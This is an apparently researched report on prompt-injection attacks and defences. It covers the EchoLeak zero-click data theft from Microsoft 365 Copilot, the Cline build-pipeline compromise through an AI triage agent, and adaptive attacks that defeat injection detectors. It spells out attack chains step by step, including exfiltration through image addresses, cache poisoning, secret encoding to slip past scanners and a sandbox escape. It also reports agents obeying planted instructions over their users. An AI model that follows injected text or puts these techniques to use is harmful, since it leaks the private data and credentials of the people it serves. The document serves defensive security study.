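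The email also gave compliance as a reason not to mention it, so Copilot did not name the email as a source. Reddy and Gujral note that the employee would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

### What each component took for granted

| Component | What the design assumed | Why that failed | Review question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | A message without malware or a phishing link is harmless | The harm was in plain text that Copilot would read later | Who outside the company can add text to the places Copilot searches? |
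| Injection classifier | Instructions for an AI system look different from instructions for a person | The email addressed its human recipient | What can happen if the classifier misses an email? |
| Retrieval | Any relevant text the employee may read belongs in the prompt | A stranger wrote text to seem relevant | Can outside text and private files enter the same prompt? |
| Model | It will treat retrieved text as information | It followed instructions in that text | Which private data could an injected instruction use? |
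| Link and image filter | Outside addresses appear in the usual Markdown form | The display program accepted another form | Does the filter recognise every form the display program accepts? |
| Browser's image policy | Requests to Microsoft's domains stay with Microsoft | A Teams service fetched whatever address it received | Will any allowed domain contact an address that a stranger supplies? |
| List of sources | Copilot will name the emails it used | The email told it not to | Does program code or the model decide which sources appear? |

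These questions are easier to write after the attack. Still, a tester could have found the flaws in the filter and the Teams service without knowing anything about language models. Both were ordinary web flaws that Microsoft could fix without changing what Copilot does for its users.

### Why mixed retrieval is a design flaw

The retrieval step had no such bug. It found relevant text that the employee had permission to read, as designed. The employee is allowed to read both the stranger's email and the merger plan, so a permission check on either would pass. But nobody checked whether the email's author should be able to influence what Copilot does with the plan.

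Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation": instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's consent. Ravia compares the model to a Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it. Someone with few privileges can try to make such a program open files that they could not open themselves. In the same way, a stranger's email can try to make the model use company files that the model can access but the stranger can't. The Hacker News (2025) also traces the attack to Copilot combining Outlook and SharePoint content by default without isolating trust boundaries.

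Blocking the image request would not remove this flaw. A stranger's email could still put false bank details into Copilot's answer to a question about where to pay a supplier, although no data would leave the company. Any new way for Copilot to send data outside the company could also reopen the leak.

The design is common too. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a comment with the same title as Aim's disclosure, Willison described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products and as another case of the lethal trifecta.

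Copilot is useful largely because it can combine internal and outside sources. An employee who asks whether a supplier's latest offer fits the budget wants Copilot to read the supplier's email and the internal budget together. Inside and outside text are also hard to separate, because a colleague may paste a supplier's message into an internal document. A rule that treats everything on SharePoint as trusted would then apply to the supplier's words too. Mixing sources can therefore be reasonable, but only if the application limits what an answer can do once outside text has entered the prompt.

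### Severity, fix and exploitation

Microsoft's advisory describes the flaw as AI command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reports Microsoft's score of 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) assessed the flaw separately, and its ratings, as recorded in CVEFeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), give a score of 7.5.

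Microsoft and the NVD both rated the attack as requiring no account and no action from the victim. The rating for victim action is correct if asking Copilot an everyday question doesn't count as an action. Their scores differ because Microsoft also decided that the attacker could alter some data and that the damage spread beyond the component with the flaw, which CVSS calls a change of scope. Changing the scope alone would raise the NVD's score from 7.5 to 8.6, so most of the gap comes from disagreement over whether the attack crossed a security boundary.

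Microsoft had begun work on a fix by April and deployed it on its own servers in May, about four months after Aim's report. Aim and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June. Customers did not have to install anything, but Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack before the fix. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips footnote-style links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and customers reportedly gained options to restrict its use of outside messages in some contexts.

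Nobody has reported a real attack. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. A copy of the public record in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists exploitation as "none" but marks the attack as automatable, so an attacker could have repeated it against many targets. Outsiders can't easily check Microsoft's statement, because both Copilot and the Teams service that forwarded the data ran on Microsoft's servers.

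### Changes that would break the chain

In July 2025, Microsoft (2025) described the two kinds of defence it uses against indirect prompt injection: probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail.

The probabilistic group includes a classifier called Prompt Shields and a technique called Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. Spotlighting can put random markers around the text, insert a special character between its words, or encode all of it in a format such as base64. The system prompt includes an instruction not to obey anything in the marked text.

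Microsoft does not expect to block every injection this way, so it also tries to prevent harm from those that succeed. Customers can restrict which files Copilot uses, for instance by labelling files as sensitive. Microsoft blocks known ways of getting data out, including Markdown images. Some actions also need the user's approval. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it.

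EchoLeak got past both probabilistic and deterministic defences. The classifier was probabilistic, so it could be expected to miss some attacks. The link filter and the image policy were deterministic and applied their rules exactly, but such defences guarantee only what their rules cover, and these rules did not cover footnote-style links or a Microsoft service that forwards requests.

Different changes would break the chain at different links, and most would make Copilot less useful:

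| Change | How it would affect EchoLeak | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Mark outside text as having no authority | The model might ignore the email's instructions | Small, but Copilot may also ignore a request the employee wants it to act on |
| Leave outside email out of retrieval unless the employee asks for it | The email would not enter a prompt about parental leave | Answers about suppliers or customers may miss their latest messages |
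| Use either internal or outside sources for each answer, never both | The email and private files could not share a prompt | Copilot cannot compare an offer with a budget |
| Keep sensitive files away from Copilot | The attack could steal less | Copilot cannot summarise those files |
| Remove every outside link and image after fully parsing the answer | The image would never appear | Answers lose some useful links and pictures |
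| Load only images whose exact address trusted code has approved | The browser would reject an address that the model made up | Some legitimate images and previews stop working |
| Ask the employee before contacting an outside server | The employee could refuse the request | More interruptions, and people may approve requests out of habit |

Keeping outside email and private material in separate answers works only if the application also clears earlier private material from the conversation. Otherwise, an answer based on outside email could still expose the merger discussion.

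Reddy and Gujral rate eight such defences against each step of the attack. They describe the ratings in one passage as test results, but state elsewhere that they ran no experiments, so the ratings are predictions. The ratings also seem to conflict with the paper's text on the second change in the table above. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, yet they rate defaulting to internal sources as failing to stop zero-click theft. Both could be true, since an employee who asks for a summary of today's email brings the stranger's message into the prompt anyway.

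The most worthwhile defence for Copilot is probably to approve images by exact address, in code that the model can't influence. Employees would lose little, and the defence doesn't depend on recognising an injection. Approving whole domains is weaker, because the Teams address that leaked the data was on an approved domain. But image controls protect only that route, so every other part of Copilot that can contact a server would need similar controls.

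### Copilot flaws disclosed in 2026

Several of the Copilot flaws disclosed in 2026 repeat part of EchoLeak, and one set repeats nearly all of it.

In January, the security company Varonis disclosed Reprompt, an attack that places instructions in the address of a genuine Copilot link. Copilot ran them after a single click, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Copilot's protection against leaks applied only to the first request, so the instructions made Copilot repeat each action. The attacker's server could then send Copilot new questions based on its earlier answers. Reprompt did not affect companies that used Microsoft 365 Copilot.

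SearchLeak, which Varonis disclosed in June, did. It also started with a click on a genuine Microsoft link and could extract email, calendar details and files. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft rated it critical but scored it 6.5, while the NVD gave it 7.5. In August, Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, which combined malicious links with false entries in Copilot's long-term memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Like EchoLeak, these three attacks got private data out of Copilot, but their instructions arrived through a link instead of a retrieved email. Separating outside email from internal files would not have blocked those instructions.

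Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes another way to extract data, through Copilot's preview of HTML pages. Rehberger had earlier reported the flaw that led Microsoft to block Markdown images. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists a score of 5.3 for the preview flaw, which Microsoft again rated critical. A critical rating in these advisories is therefore a poor guide to how closely a flaw resembles EchoLeak.

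Other advisories are too brief to compare. GCVE (2026) lists a March flaw with almost the same one-sentence description as EchoLeak and a score of 7.1. Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026) reports three more information leaks that Microsoft disclosed on 7 May. A shared description such as "information disclosure" does not show that an outside email started the attack.

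One Copilot fault involved no attacker. According to People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, Copilot summarised confidential emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite data protection policies. Microsoft has fixed the fault, but it weakens the case for relying on sensitivity labels to limit what an attacker can steal through prompt injection.

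The closest match came on 3 December, from the team that had found EchoLeak. Cato Networks had bought Aim in September 2025, and the researchers now work as Cato AI Labs. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, announced three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each began with an outside email that Copilot processed during an ordinary request, and each got past Microsoft's injection classifier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes three ways out:

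- Copilot put private data in an image's address, and Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched the address.
- Copilot created a document that contained such an address, and Microsoft's background systems contacted it. This worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.
- Copilot ran Python code that sent the data straight to an outside server. Microsoft's documentation stated that the code's isolated environment blocked outgoing traffic, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*.

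The Bing route is the most direct repeat, with Bing in place of Teams. Bing was already on the list of allowed image domains that Ravia published in 2025. Testing every domain on that list for services that forward requests might have found this route earlier, if Bing's forwarding service existed then. Microsoft had written in July 2025 that it looks for variants of the same flaw when it receives such reports.

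Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November. Each fix took between four and sixteen weeks, probably less time than EchoLeak's. Cato knew of no affected customers. Its researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, so it benefits from that conclusion, but the attacks do support it with respect to Copilot's design. Outside email could still direct what Copilot did with private data, and two of the three routes for extracting data used features that create files or run code, which an image policy does not control.

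## An AI agent in a build pipeline: the Cline compromise

Agents that help maintain software often start unsupervised as soon as a stranger writes to the project, whereas Microsoft 365 Copilot processes a stranger's email only when an employee asks it something. In December 2025, the makers of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool with about five million installs, set up such an agent to sort incoming bug reports. Two months later, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline.

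### Automated jobs and the secrets they hold

Programmers on the same project merge their changes into a shared copy of the code, often several times a day. In continuous integration, automated jobs build and test the code each time. Many projects use the same system to publish releases, and engineers call the whole arrangement a build pipeline.

Cline keeps its code on GitHub, whose build automation system is called GitHub Actions. Maintainers write workflows, short files that name an event and list the steps to run when it happens. The event may be a time of day, a new issue (a public bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). GitHub runs the steps on a temporary machine, called a runner, and then discards it. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on a public project, so outsiders can start some workflows.

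Some workflows hold secrets, such as a publishing token, which lets its holder release new versions under the project's name. Each workflow receives only the secrets listed in its file. But workflows on the default branch, the main copy of the code, share a cache, which stores downloaded files so that later runs can reuse them.

### From an issue title to the release tokens

Cline's maintainers added the triage workflow on 21 December. It ran Anthropic's Claude whenever anyone opened an issue. The security researcher Adnan Khan, in *Clinejection* (2026), described how an attacker could get from there to Cline's release tokens:

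1. The attacker opens an issue whose title contains an instruction to install a package. The workflow pastes the title into Claude's prompt.
2. Claude installs the package with its Bash tool, which runs shell commands. The installation runs a script that the attacker wrote, and Claude has no chance to inspect it first.
3. The script fills the shared cache with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub deletes the least recently used entries to make room, including those that Cline's nightly release workflow uses.
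4. The script saves poisoned entries under the same names.
5. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly workflow restores the poisoned entries and runs the attacker's code. This workflow holds tokens for two marketplaces for code-editor extensions and for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line version.

The third step had become much easier a month before Cline added the agent. No workflow can overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage workflow lacked permission to delete one. But on 20 November GitHub began clearing overfull caches immediately instead of once every 24 hours, so an attacker could replace the entries within a single run.

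The nightly workflow published test versions, but its tokens could also publish production releases. The two marketplaces tie a token to a publisher rather than a product, and Cline used the same npm package for test and production releases.

### What Khan demonstrated and what the attacker did

Khan tested the injection in a copy of Cline's repository. Claude Opus 4.5, the model Cline used, ran the command in every attempt. Khan had used the cache technique successfully on other projects but does not report testing it on Cline's.

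| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately. Cline does not act on this report or on three later messages. |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release workflows fail in an unusual way. |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw. Within 30 minutes Cline removes the vulnerable workflows and starts replacing its tokens. |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold working npm and OpenVSX tokens for Cline. Khan warns Cline. |
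| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old tokens. |
| 17 February, 11:26 UTC | Somebody publishes version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm. |
| 17 February, 19:23 UTC | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0, and marks 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later. |

*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, explains why the npm token still worked. Staff had deleted the wrong one. They then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens even though the exposed one was still active.

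It is less certain how the attacker got the token. A retelling posted on LWN (2026) states as fact that it was through an injected issue title. Khan calls the triage workflow the most obvious route but does not claim to know, and Rizwan describes only what an attacker could have done with that workflow. Neither identifies a malicious issue.

Somebody probably poisoned Cline's cache before Khan published the flaw. The best evidence is the run of failures that began on 31 January, when a clean-up step that almost never fails started failing without producing any output. This is a known symptom of Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had released earlier. The failures do not establish whether the attacker got in through Claude, or whether the same person published version 2.3.0.

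### The unauthorised release and the fixes

Version 2.3.0 was available for about eight hours. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) puts downloads at about 4,000. Automated build systems also download packages, so the number of people affected is unknown. Apart from the version number, the release differed from the previous one only in one added script that installed the latest version of the agent OpenClaw.

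Rizwan describes this payload as benign. Likhith, whose employer StepSecurity sells pipeline monitoring, calls it dangerous because OpenClaw has broad access to a computer and can keep running in the background. Likhith also cites a critical flaw in OpenClaw, but OpenClaw's developers had fixed it in late January, so it would not have affected these installations. Still, OpenClaw has had hundreds of published flaws, and nobody who updated Cline had agreed to install it. The same script could just as easily have installed a password stealer.

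StepSecurity's monitor flagged the release after 14 minutes. Someone had published it manually from a user account, and it lacked a provenance attestation, a signed record that links a package to its source code and the workflow that built it. According to Likhith, all earlier legitimate releases came through an automated process that produces these records. Rizwan lists publishing only through that process among the fixes. If both are right, Cline had already adopted the safer method but left a token for the older method active.

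Cline also removed its AI triage workflows and stopped using caches in any workflow that holds publishing credentials. Either change would have broken the attack chain that Khan described. Staff who replace a token must now confirm that the old one no longer works. Khan also recommended publishing nightly versions under a separate name with separate credentials, so that an attacker who stole a nightly token could not use it to publish to production users.

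In June, GitHub made the default branch's cache read-only for workflows that outsiders can trigger, according to its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). The shared-cache weakness did not depend on AI. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* describes how an attacker reached the cache through a pull request in the May compromise of TanStack, a JavaScript project.

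### Why each workflow looked acceptable alone

The triage workflow could read Cline's code and write to issues but could not change the code. Its runner was temporary, and the only secret it exposed directly was the API key for Claude. A reviewer who overlooked the build cache might have concluded that an attacker could at worst post silly replies and run up a bill. *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024), an earlier post on Khan's site, describes a similar workflow that ran strangers' code with a read-only token and no secrets. Khan dismissed it as a false positive before considering the cache.

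The nightly workflow ran on a schedule, and outsiders could not start it. As a safeguard, it reused cached packages only if a fingerprint of the project's dependency list matched exactly, but it did not check the packages themselves. The list is public, so an attacker could compute the same fingerprint and attach it to poisoned files.

The production workflow did not use the cache, and a maintainer had to approve each production release. But the approval applied only to the workflow, so anyone who stole a token with the same permissions as the production token could publish from their own computer.

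Comparing the files side by side might not have revealed the problem either. GitHub gave every workflow access to the cache, even if its file never mentioned caching, so nothing in the triage file connected it to the nightly release. TanStack's maintainers wrote in their workflow file that they had split its jobs to separate trusted work from untrusted work, but the cache still connected the two.

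The triage file did contain one obvious warning sign. It let any GitHub user start an agent that could run shell commands, which Rizwan now describes as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

### A review that would have found the path

A reviewer could have found the path with four questions, all of which the workflow files and GitHub's documentation could answer:

| Question | Answer for Cline | Safer design |
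|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger the agent? | Anyone with a GitHub account | People with write access, or anyone once a maintainer has approved the run |
| What can it run? | Any shell command | File reads and a few fixed commands for handling issues |
| What does it share with other jobs? | The default branch's cache | Nothing that a release job uses |
| Which secrets do those jobs hold? | Three publishing tokens, all valid for production | Credentials that work only for nightly versions, or that expire after each run |

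The easiest approach is probably to start from the last question and work backwards. The reviewer lists the publishing tokens and the jobs that hold them, then everything those jobs load, including caches and files from other jobs. For each item, the reviewer asks which other jobs can write to it and who can start those jobs. At Cline, this leads from the tokens to the nightly workflow, then to the cache, and then to a triage agent that anyone could trigger.

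### How many projects have the flaw

Cline's maintainers could have read about this kind of flaw before they added the agent. *PromptPwnd*, which Daelman published on 4 December 2025, describes workflows that put text from strangers into an agent's prompt and give the agent powerful tools or tokens. Daelman works for Aikido, which sells security scanning. The post calls the setting that lets any user trigger Claude "extremely dangerous", and Cline switched that setting on 17 days later.

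Aikido's main example was the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. An attacker could write an issue that made the triage agent copy its secret keys into the issue's text, where anyone could read them. Aikido tested this in a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed the flaw within four days of the report. Aikido also claims that the pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies, but it doesn't name them or say how many projects it examined, so readers can't calculate how common the pattern is.

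*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, May 2026) examined 13,392 workflows that use AI, from 10,792 repositories. The researchers' tool, TaintAWI, applies taint analysis to workflow files, following text from an issue or pull request into a prompt and then the model's answer into any later script. TaintAWI reported 519 flaws, and the researchers judged 496 of them exploitable after reviewing each by hand. These were in 440 repositories, or 4.1% of those examined.

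The rate varies greatly depending on which ready-made component, or "action", a project uses to call the model. The shares below are calculated from the study's counts.

| Action | Workflows using it | Exploitable | Share | Has a setting for who may trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub AI Inference | 795 | 393 | 49% | No |
| Google Gemini CLI | 244 | 31 | 13% | No |
| OpenAI Codex | 492 | 14 | 2.8% | Yes |
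| Claude Code | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |

By default, the Codex and Claude Code actions do not run for users without write access, so a project becomes vulnerable only if it disables that protection, as Cline did. This probably explains much of the difference, although projects also use the actions for different jobs. AI Inference mostly returns text, and many projects use it to summarise new issues from the public. Copying also seems to play a part, since seven of the 26 cases that drew a response from maintainers are in files called summary.yml.

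Most of the 496 flaws are probably less serious than Cline's. An attacker could use 391 of them to change something on GitHub, though the change may be only a label or a comment. An attacker could use 307 of them to influence shell commands or other tools. The study did not measure how many could lead to a release.

TaintAWI would also have missed the second half of the Cline chain, because the study excludes cache poisoning. GitHub documents a cache-poisoning rule for CodeQL, the static analyser used in the OpenClaw audit. That rule applies to workflows that run injected or untrusted code, but Cline's workflow had none until Claude installed some. Each tool covers part of the path, so a reviewer would have to connect the parts.

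### Attacks on live workflows

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran attacks instead of analysing files. They created temporary GitHub repositories, installed AI workflows based on tools from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and tried eleven attacks five times each. Every provider's workflow was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

Instructions placed in the text of an issue or pull request usually failed. Six of the nine models the researchers tested resisted all of these attacks, including two Claude models from the same generation as the one Cline used. But the model Cline used followed Khan's injected title every time, possibly because Khan had worded it as an error message from a tool. Five failed attempts are also weak evidence of safety, since the researchers calculate that an attack could succeed up to 43% of the time and still fail five times in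 a row.

Attacks through a project's instruction file worked much better. Coding agents load a project's standing instructions from a file with a fixed name, such as CLAUDE.md. If an outsider's pull request adds or changes that file, the workflow may load the outsider's version before the agent reviews the pull request. In that case, seven of the nine models followed both attacks the researchers tried, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both. One attack made the reviewing agent ignore a security flaw in the proposed code, which requires no tools.

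The researchers also measured how much defences interfere with legitimate tasks. Without defences, all nine attacks that arrived by pull request succeeded. A setting that stops GitHub's download step from leaving a credential on the runner blocked three attacks and did not interfere with any of five legitimate tasks. When the researchers also restricted the agent's tools and removed instruction files, two attacks still succeeded and one legitimate task failed. Refusing to run the agent for unknown contributors blocked all nine attacks, but those contributors then get no automated review.

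Simulated tests can miss such flaws. Isbarov and colleagues compared their results with those from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that simulates an agent's tools. Of 14 attack routes that worked on GitHub, AgentDojo classified ten as safe, mainly because its simulated runner contained no leftover credentials to steal.

GitHub's Copilot agent had more protection than Cline's agent, but it also leaked secrets. In April 2026, Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. Copilot removed secrets from the environment where it ran commands, scanned its output for secrets and restricted its network access. The attack read the secrets from another process on the same machine, encoded them to avoid detection by the scanner, and sent them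 out in an ordinary code upload.

Restricting who can open issues would not cover everything a coding agent reads. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, put malicious instructions in the error messages an agent receives while testing software. The attacker already controls one component, such as a test server, but has no access to the victim's computer. Across five models, 94.8% of 3,000 attempts succeeded. The rate was about 60% for the finished products Codex and Claude Code. The researchers built the application for the experiment, so these rates don't show how often real projects are exposed.

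Placement mattered more than wording in that study. GPT-5.4-mini followed the same malicious text in 8.9% of attempts when it was in a debugging file, 35.6% when it was in a log and 93.3% when it came back as an error message in response to the agent's action. An agent has to act on error messages to fix a program, so it can't ignore them.

### The same path in OpenAI's Codex

In November 2026, Worty and Madder, researchers at the supply-chain security company Depi, reported an exploit chain much like Cline's in the project behind OpenAI's coding agent. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes how they started with an issue that an AI agent read to choose labels. They then escaped the agent's sandbox, poisoned the project's cache and gained control over what OpenAI could publish as its official npm package,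 which developers download millions of times a month. OpenAI permitted the disclosure.

Wang and colleagues had used the same labelling workflow as their main example in May, and OpenAI acknowledged their report. Their analysis covered the agent's tools and the labels it chose, but excluded sandbox escapes and cache poisoning, which Depi used to get from the labelling agent to the release. A severity rating based on what the labelling job was allowed to do would have been far too low.

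## Detecting injected instructions: twelve defences under adaptive attack

The attack chains that researchers described for Cline and Codex both began with an agent reading a stranger's issue. A detector that screened the issue first might have stopped them, and developers can add one without changing the model or the rest of the application. Other defences let the text through but try to make the model less likely to follow instructions in it, by changing the prompt or training the model further. An attacker can try new wording against either kind of defence if the first attempt fails.

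### How the defences work

A text classifier is a small model trained on examples of harmless and hostile text. Before the email assistant reads the supplier's message with the hidden white paragraph, the classifier gives the message a score. If the score is above a set threshold, the application withholds the message or stops the task. Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and a detector from Protect AI work this way. Google's Model Armor is a proprietary service for the same job.

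A known-answer test uses a second language model as bait. The application gives that model a secret word and tells it to repeat the word while ignoring the text that follows, which is the supplier's message. If the model doesn't repeat the word, something in the message has probably taken it over. One such detector, DataSentinel, was trained against a simulated attacker that tried to pass the test and hijack the application at the same time.

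MELON applies a related idea to agents. It runs the agent a second time, replacing the employee's request with a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same call to the send tool in both runs, the instruction to send must have come from the message.

Attention Tracker, like the skill detector Locate-and-Judge, uses a model's attention. During an injection, some of that attention shifts from the developer's instruction to the attacker's. The detector flags the message if too little attention remains on the developer's instruction. It needs the model's internal values, which companies that sell access to their models don't usually provide, so it runs on a small open model.

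Spotlighting, which Microsoft uses in Copilot, marks outside text for the model. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so the model reads it last.

Training can also teach a model which text to obey. The instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI used for GPT-4o mini, trains the model to put the system prompt above text such as a web page. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate fields marked by special tokens, which the application strips from incoming data so that an attacker can't forge them. It then trains the model on examples in which the data contains an injection and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign uses similar fields but trains the model to prefer an answer that does the user's task over one that follows the injection. StruQ and SecAlign imitate the parameterised query, but they rely on the model having learned to keep instructions and data separate,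 so the separation isn't guaranteed.

### A perfect score with the wrong threshold

A detector can rank texts perfectly and still miss most attacks. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested the detector Attention Tracker on two benchmarks. Its AUC, the probability that it rates a random hostile text as more suspicious than a random harmless one, was 1.00 on both. It caught every attack on the first benchmark, OpenPromptInjection, with no false alarms, but missed 69% of attacks on the second, which the researchers built from multiple-choice questions.

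This can happen because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose a detector gives harmless texts suspicion scores between 0 and 0.2 and hostile ones scores between 0.3 and 0.6. The ranking is perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 misses most of the attacks. A lower threshold would have worked on the multiple-choice questions, but a developer would have needed labelled attacks on that kind of text to choose it.

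The original Prompt Guard, by contrast, missed no attacks but flagged 89% of the harmless texts on one benchmark and 84% on the other.

These results came from a standard attack that combines several well-known tricks. Jia and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, one optimised against the specific defence. They used the model's internals to find wording that both made Attention Tracker less likely to flag the attack and made the model follow the injected instructions. The detector then missed up to 96% of attacks on the first benchmark and all of them on the second, though they tested only 50 cases on the first and 25 on the second.

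They also retested StruQ and SecAlign, which their developers had tested mostly with a single injected instruction to print a fixed phrase. The scores below are for Llama 3 8B on OpenPromptInjection and run from 0 to 1. The first three columns show how well the model did the attacker's task, and the last shows how well it did the user's task when there was no attack.

| Model | Standard attack | Optimised attack | Optimised against the defence | User's tasks |
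|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| StruQ | 0.03 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| SecAlign | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

StruQ and SecAlign both nearly eliminated the standard attack, but they made the model worse at ordinary work. StruQ gave little protection against optimised wording, and SecAlign gave more. An attacker needs a copy of the model to optimise wording this way, so these attacks don't apply directly to a commercial assistant whose maker keeps the model private. But the standard attack requires no such access, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.68 under it despite its training in the instruction hierarchy.

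### How the twelve defences were chosen and attacked

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., October 2025) reports adaptive attacks on twelve defences. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose defences that use a wide range of techniques, from a few extra lines in the prompt to special training. Ten defend against prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, defend against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model produce forbidden content.

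The evaluation left out defences such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's actions before it reads any outside text, because the attacks would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. The results therefore apply only to defences that try to recognise or resist hostile text.

The team used four kinds of attacker. Each proposes some text, tries it on the defended system, scores the result and uses the score to improve the text.

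- A gradient attack calculates from the model's internals which tokens to change. The team used it only on RPO.
- A reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model to write better attacks. The model gets five attempts per session and 32 sessions per case, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well.
- A search attack keeps a pool of past attempts and has Gemini 2.5 Pro write new versions of them. It gets up to 800 tries per scenario.
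- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The search attack also received each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, since a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is known. The assumption is realistic for Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector, because an attacker can download them, run them and read the scores.

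### Above 90% against most defences

The search attack ran on 80 cases from the AgentDojo benchmark. The results below are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark, and the median number of attempts covers only the cases where the search succeeded.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median attempts needed | Ordinary tasks completed |
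|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The other five defences did no better. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and in every case tried against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attack both got past DataSentinel and switched the application to a different task every time.

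Many of the successful injections presented the harmful action as a routine step the agent had to complete before answering the user, with no obvious attempt to override anything. A detector that flagged such text would also flag plenty of real office email, since colleagues often ask each other to notify someone or log a request first. The search attack on MELON produced text with one instruction for the user's real task and another for summarising, so the harmful call appeared in only one of MELON's two runs.

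Spotlighting made almost no difference on Gemini 2.5 Pro, even against the fixed attack. But Nasr and colleagues tested a version that relies on delimiters, so their result doesn't cover Microsoft's option of encoding all the outside text.

The "above 90%" result doesn't hold for every model. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a defence. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time without a defence, 47% with Spotlighting, 49% with PIGuard and 81% with Protect AI. However, the researchers expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

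### What 100% means for the human attackers

Human competitors beat every defence in the comparison. Their collective success rate of 100% covers the 29 scenarios that both they and the search attack tried, and it counts a scenario as broken if anyone succeeded, usually out of a few hundred people who tried. The search attack broke 69% with a single run per scenario. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

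Competitors found a working injection for every scenario, but single submissions usually failed. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. Defences didn't always help. In a scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% succeeded without a defence and 23.8% with Prompt Guard, possibly because competitors reused wording that had already worked on the undefended version.

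### Detectors tested in 2026

Newer detectors are trained on text that looks more like what an agent reads. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen detectors released between 2023 and 2026. To produce tool outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for tasks in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and the customer-service simulation τ-bench, without running a language model. Liu then added injections and ran the same calls again. A third benchmark, BIPIA, hides injections in emails, tables and answers about code.

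The first two columns below use each detector's default threshold. The last three give the share of injections caught when the threshold allows 1% false alarms.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
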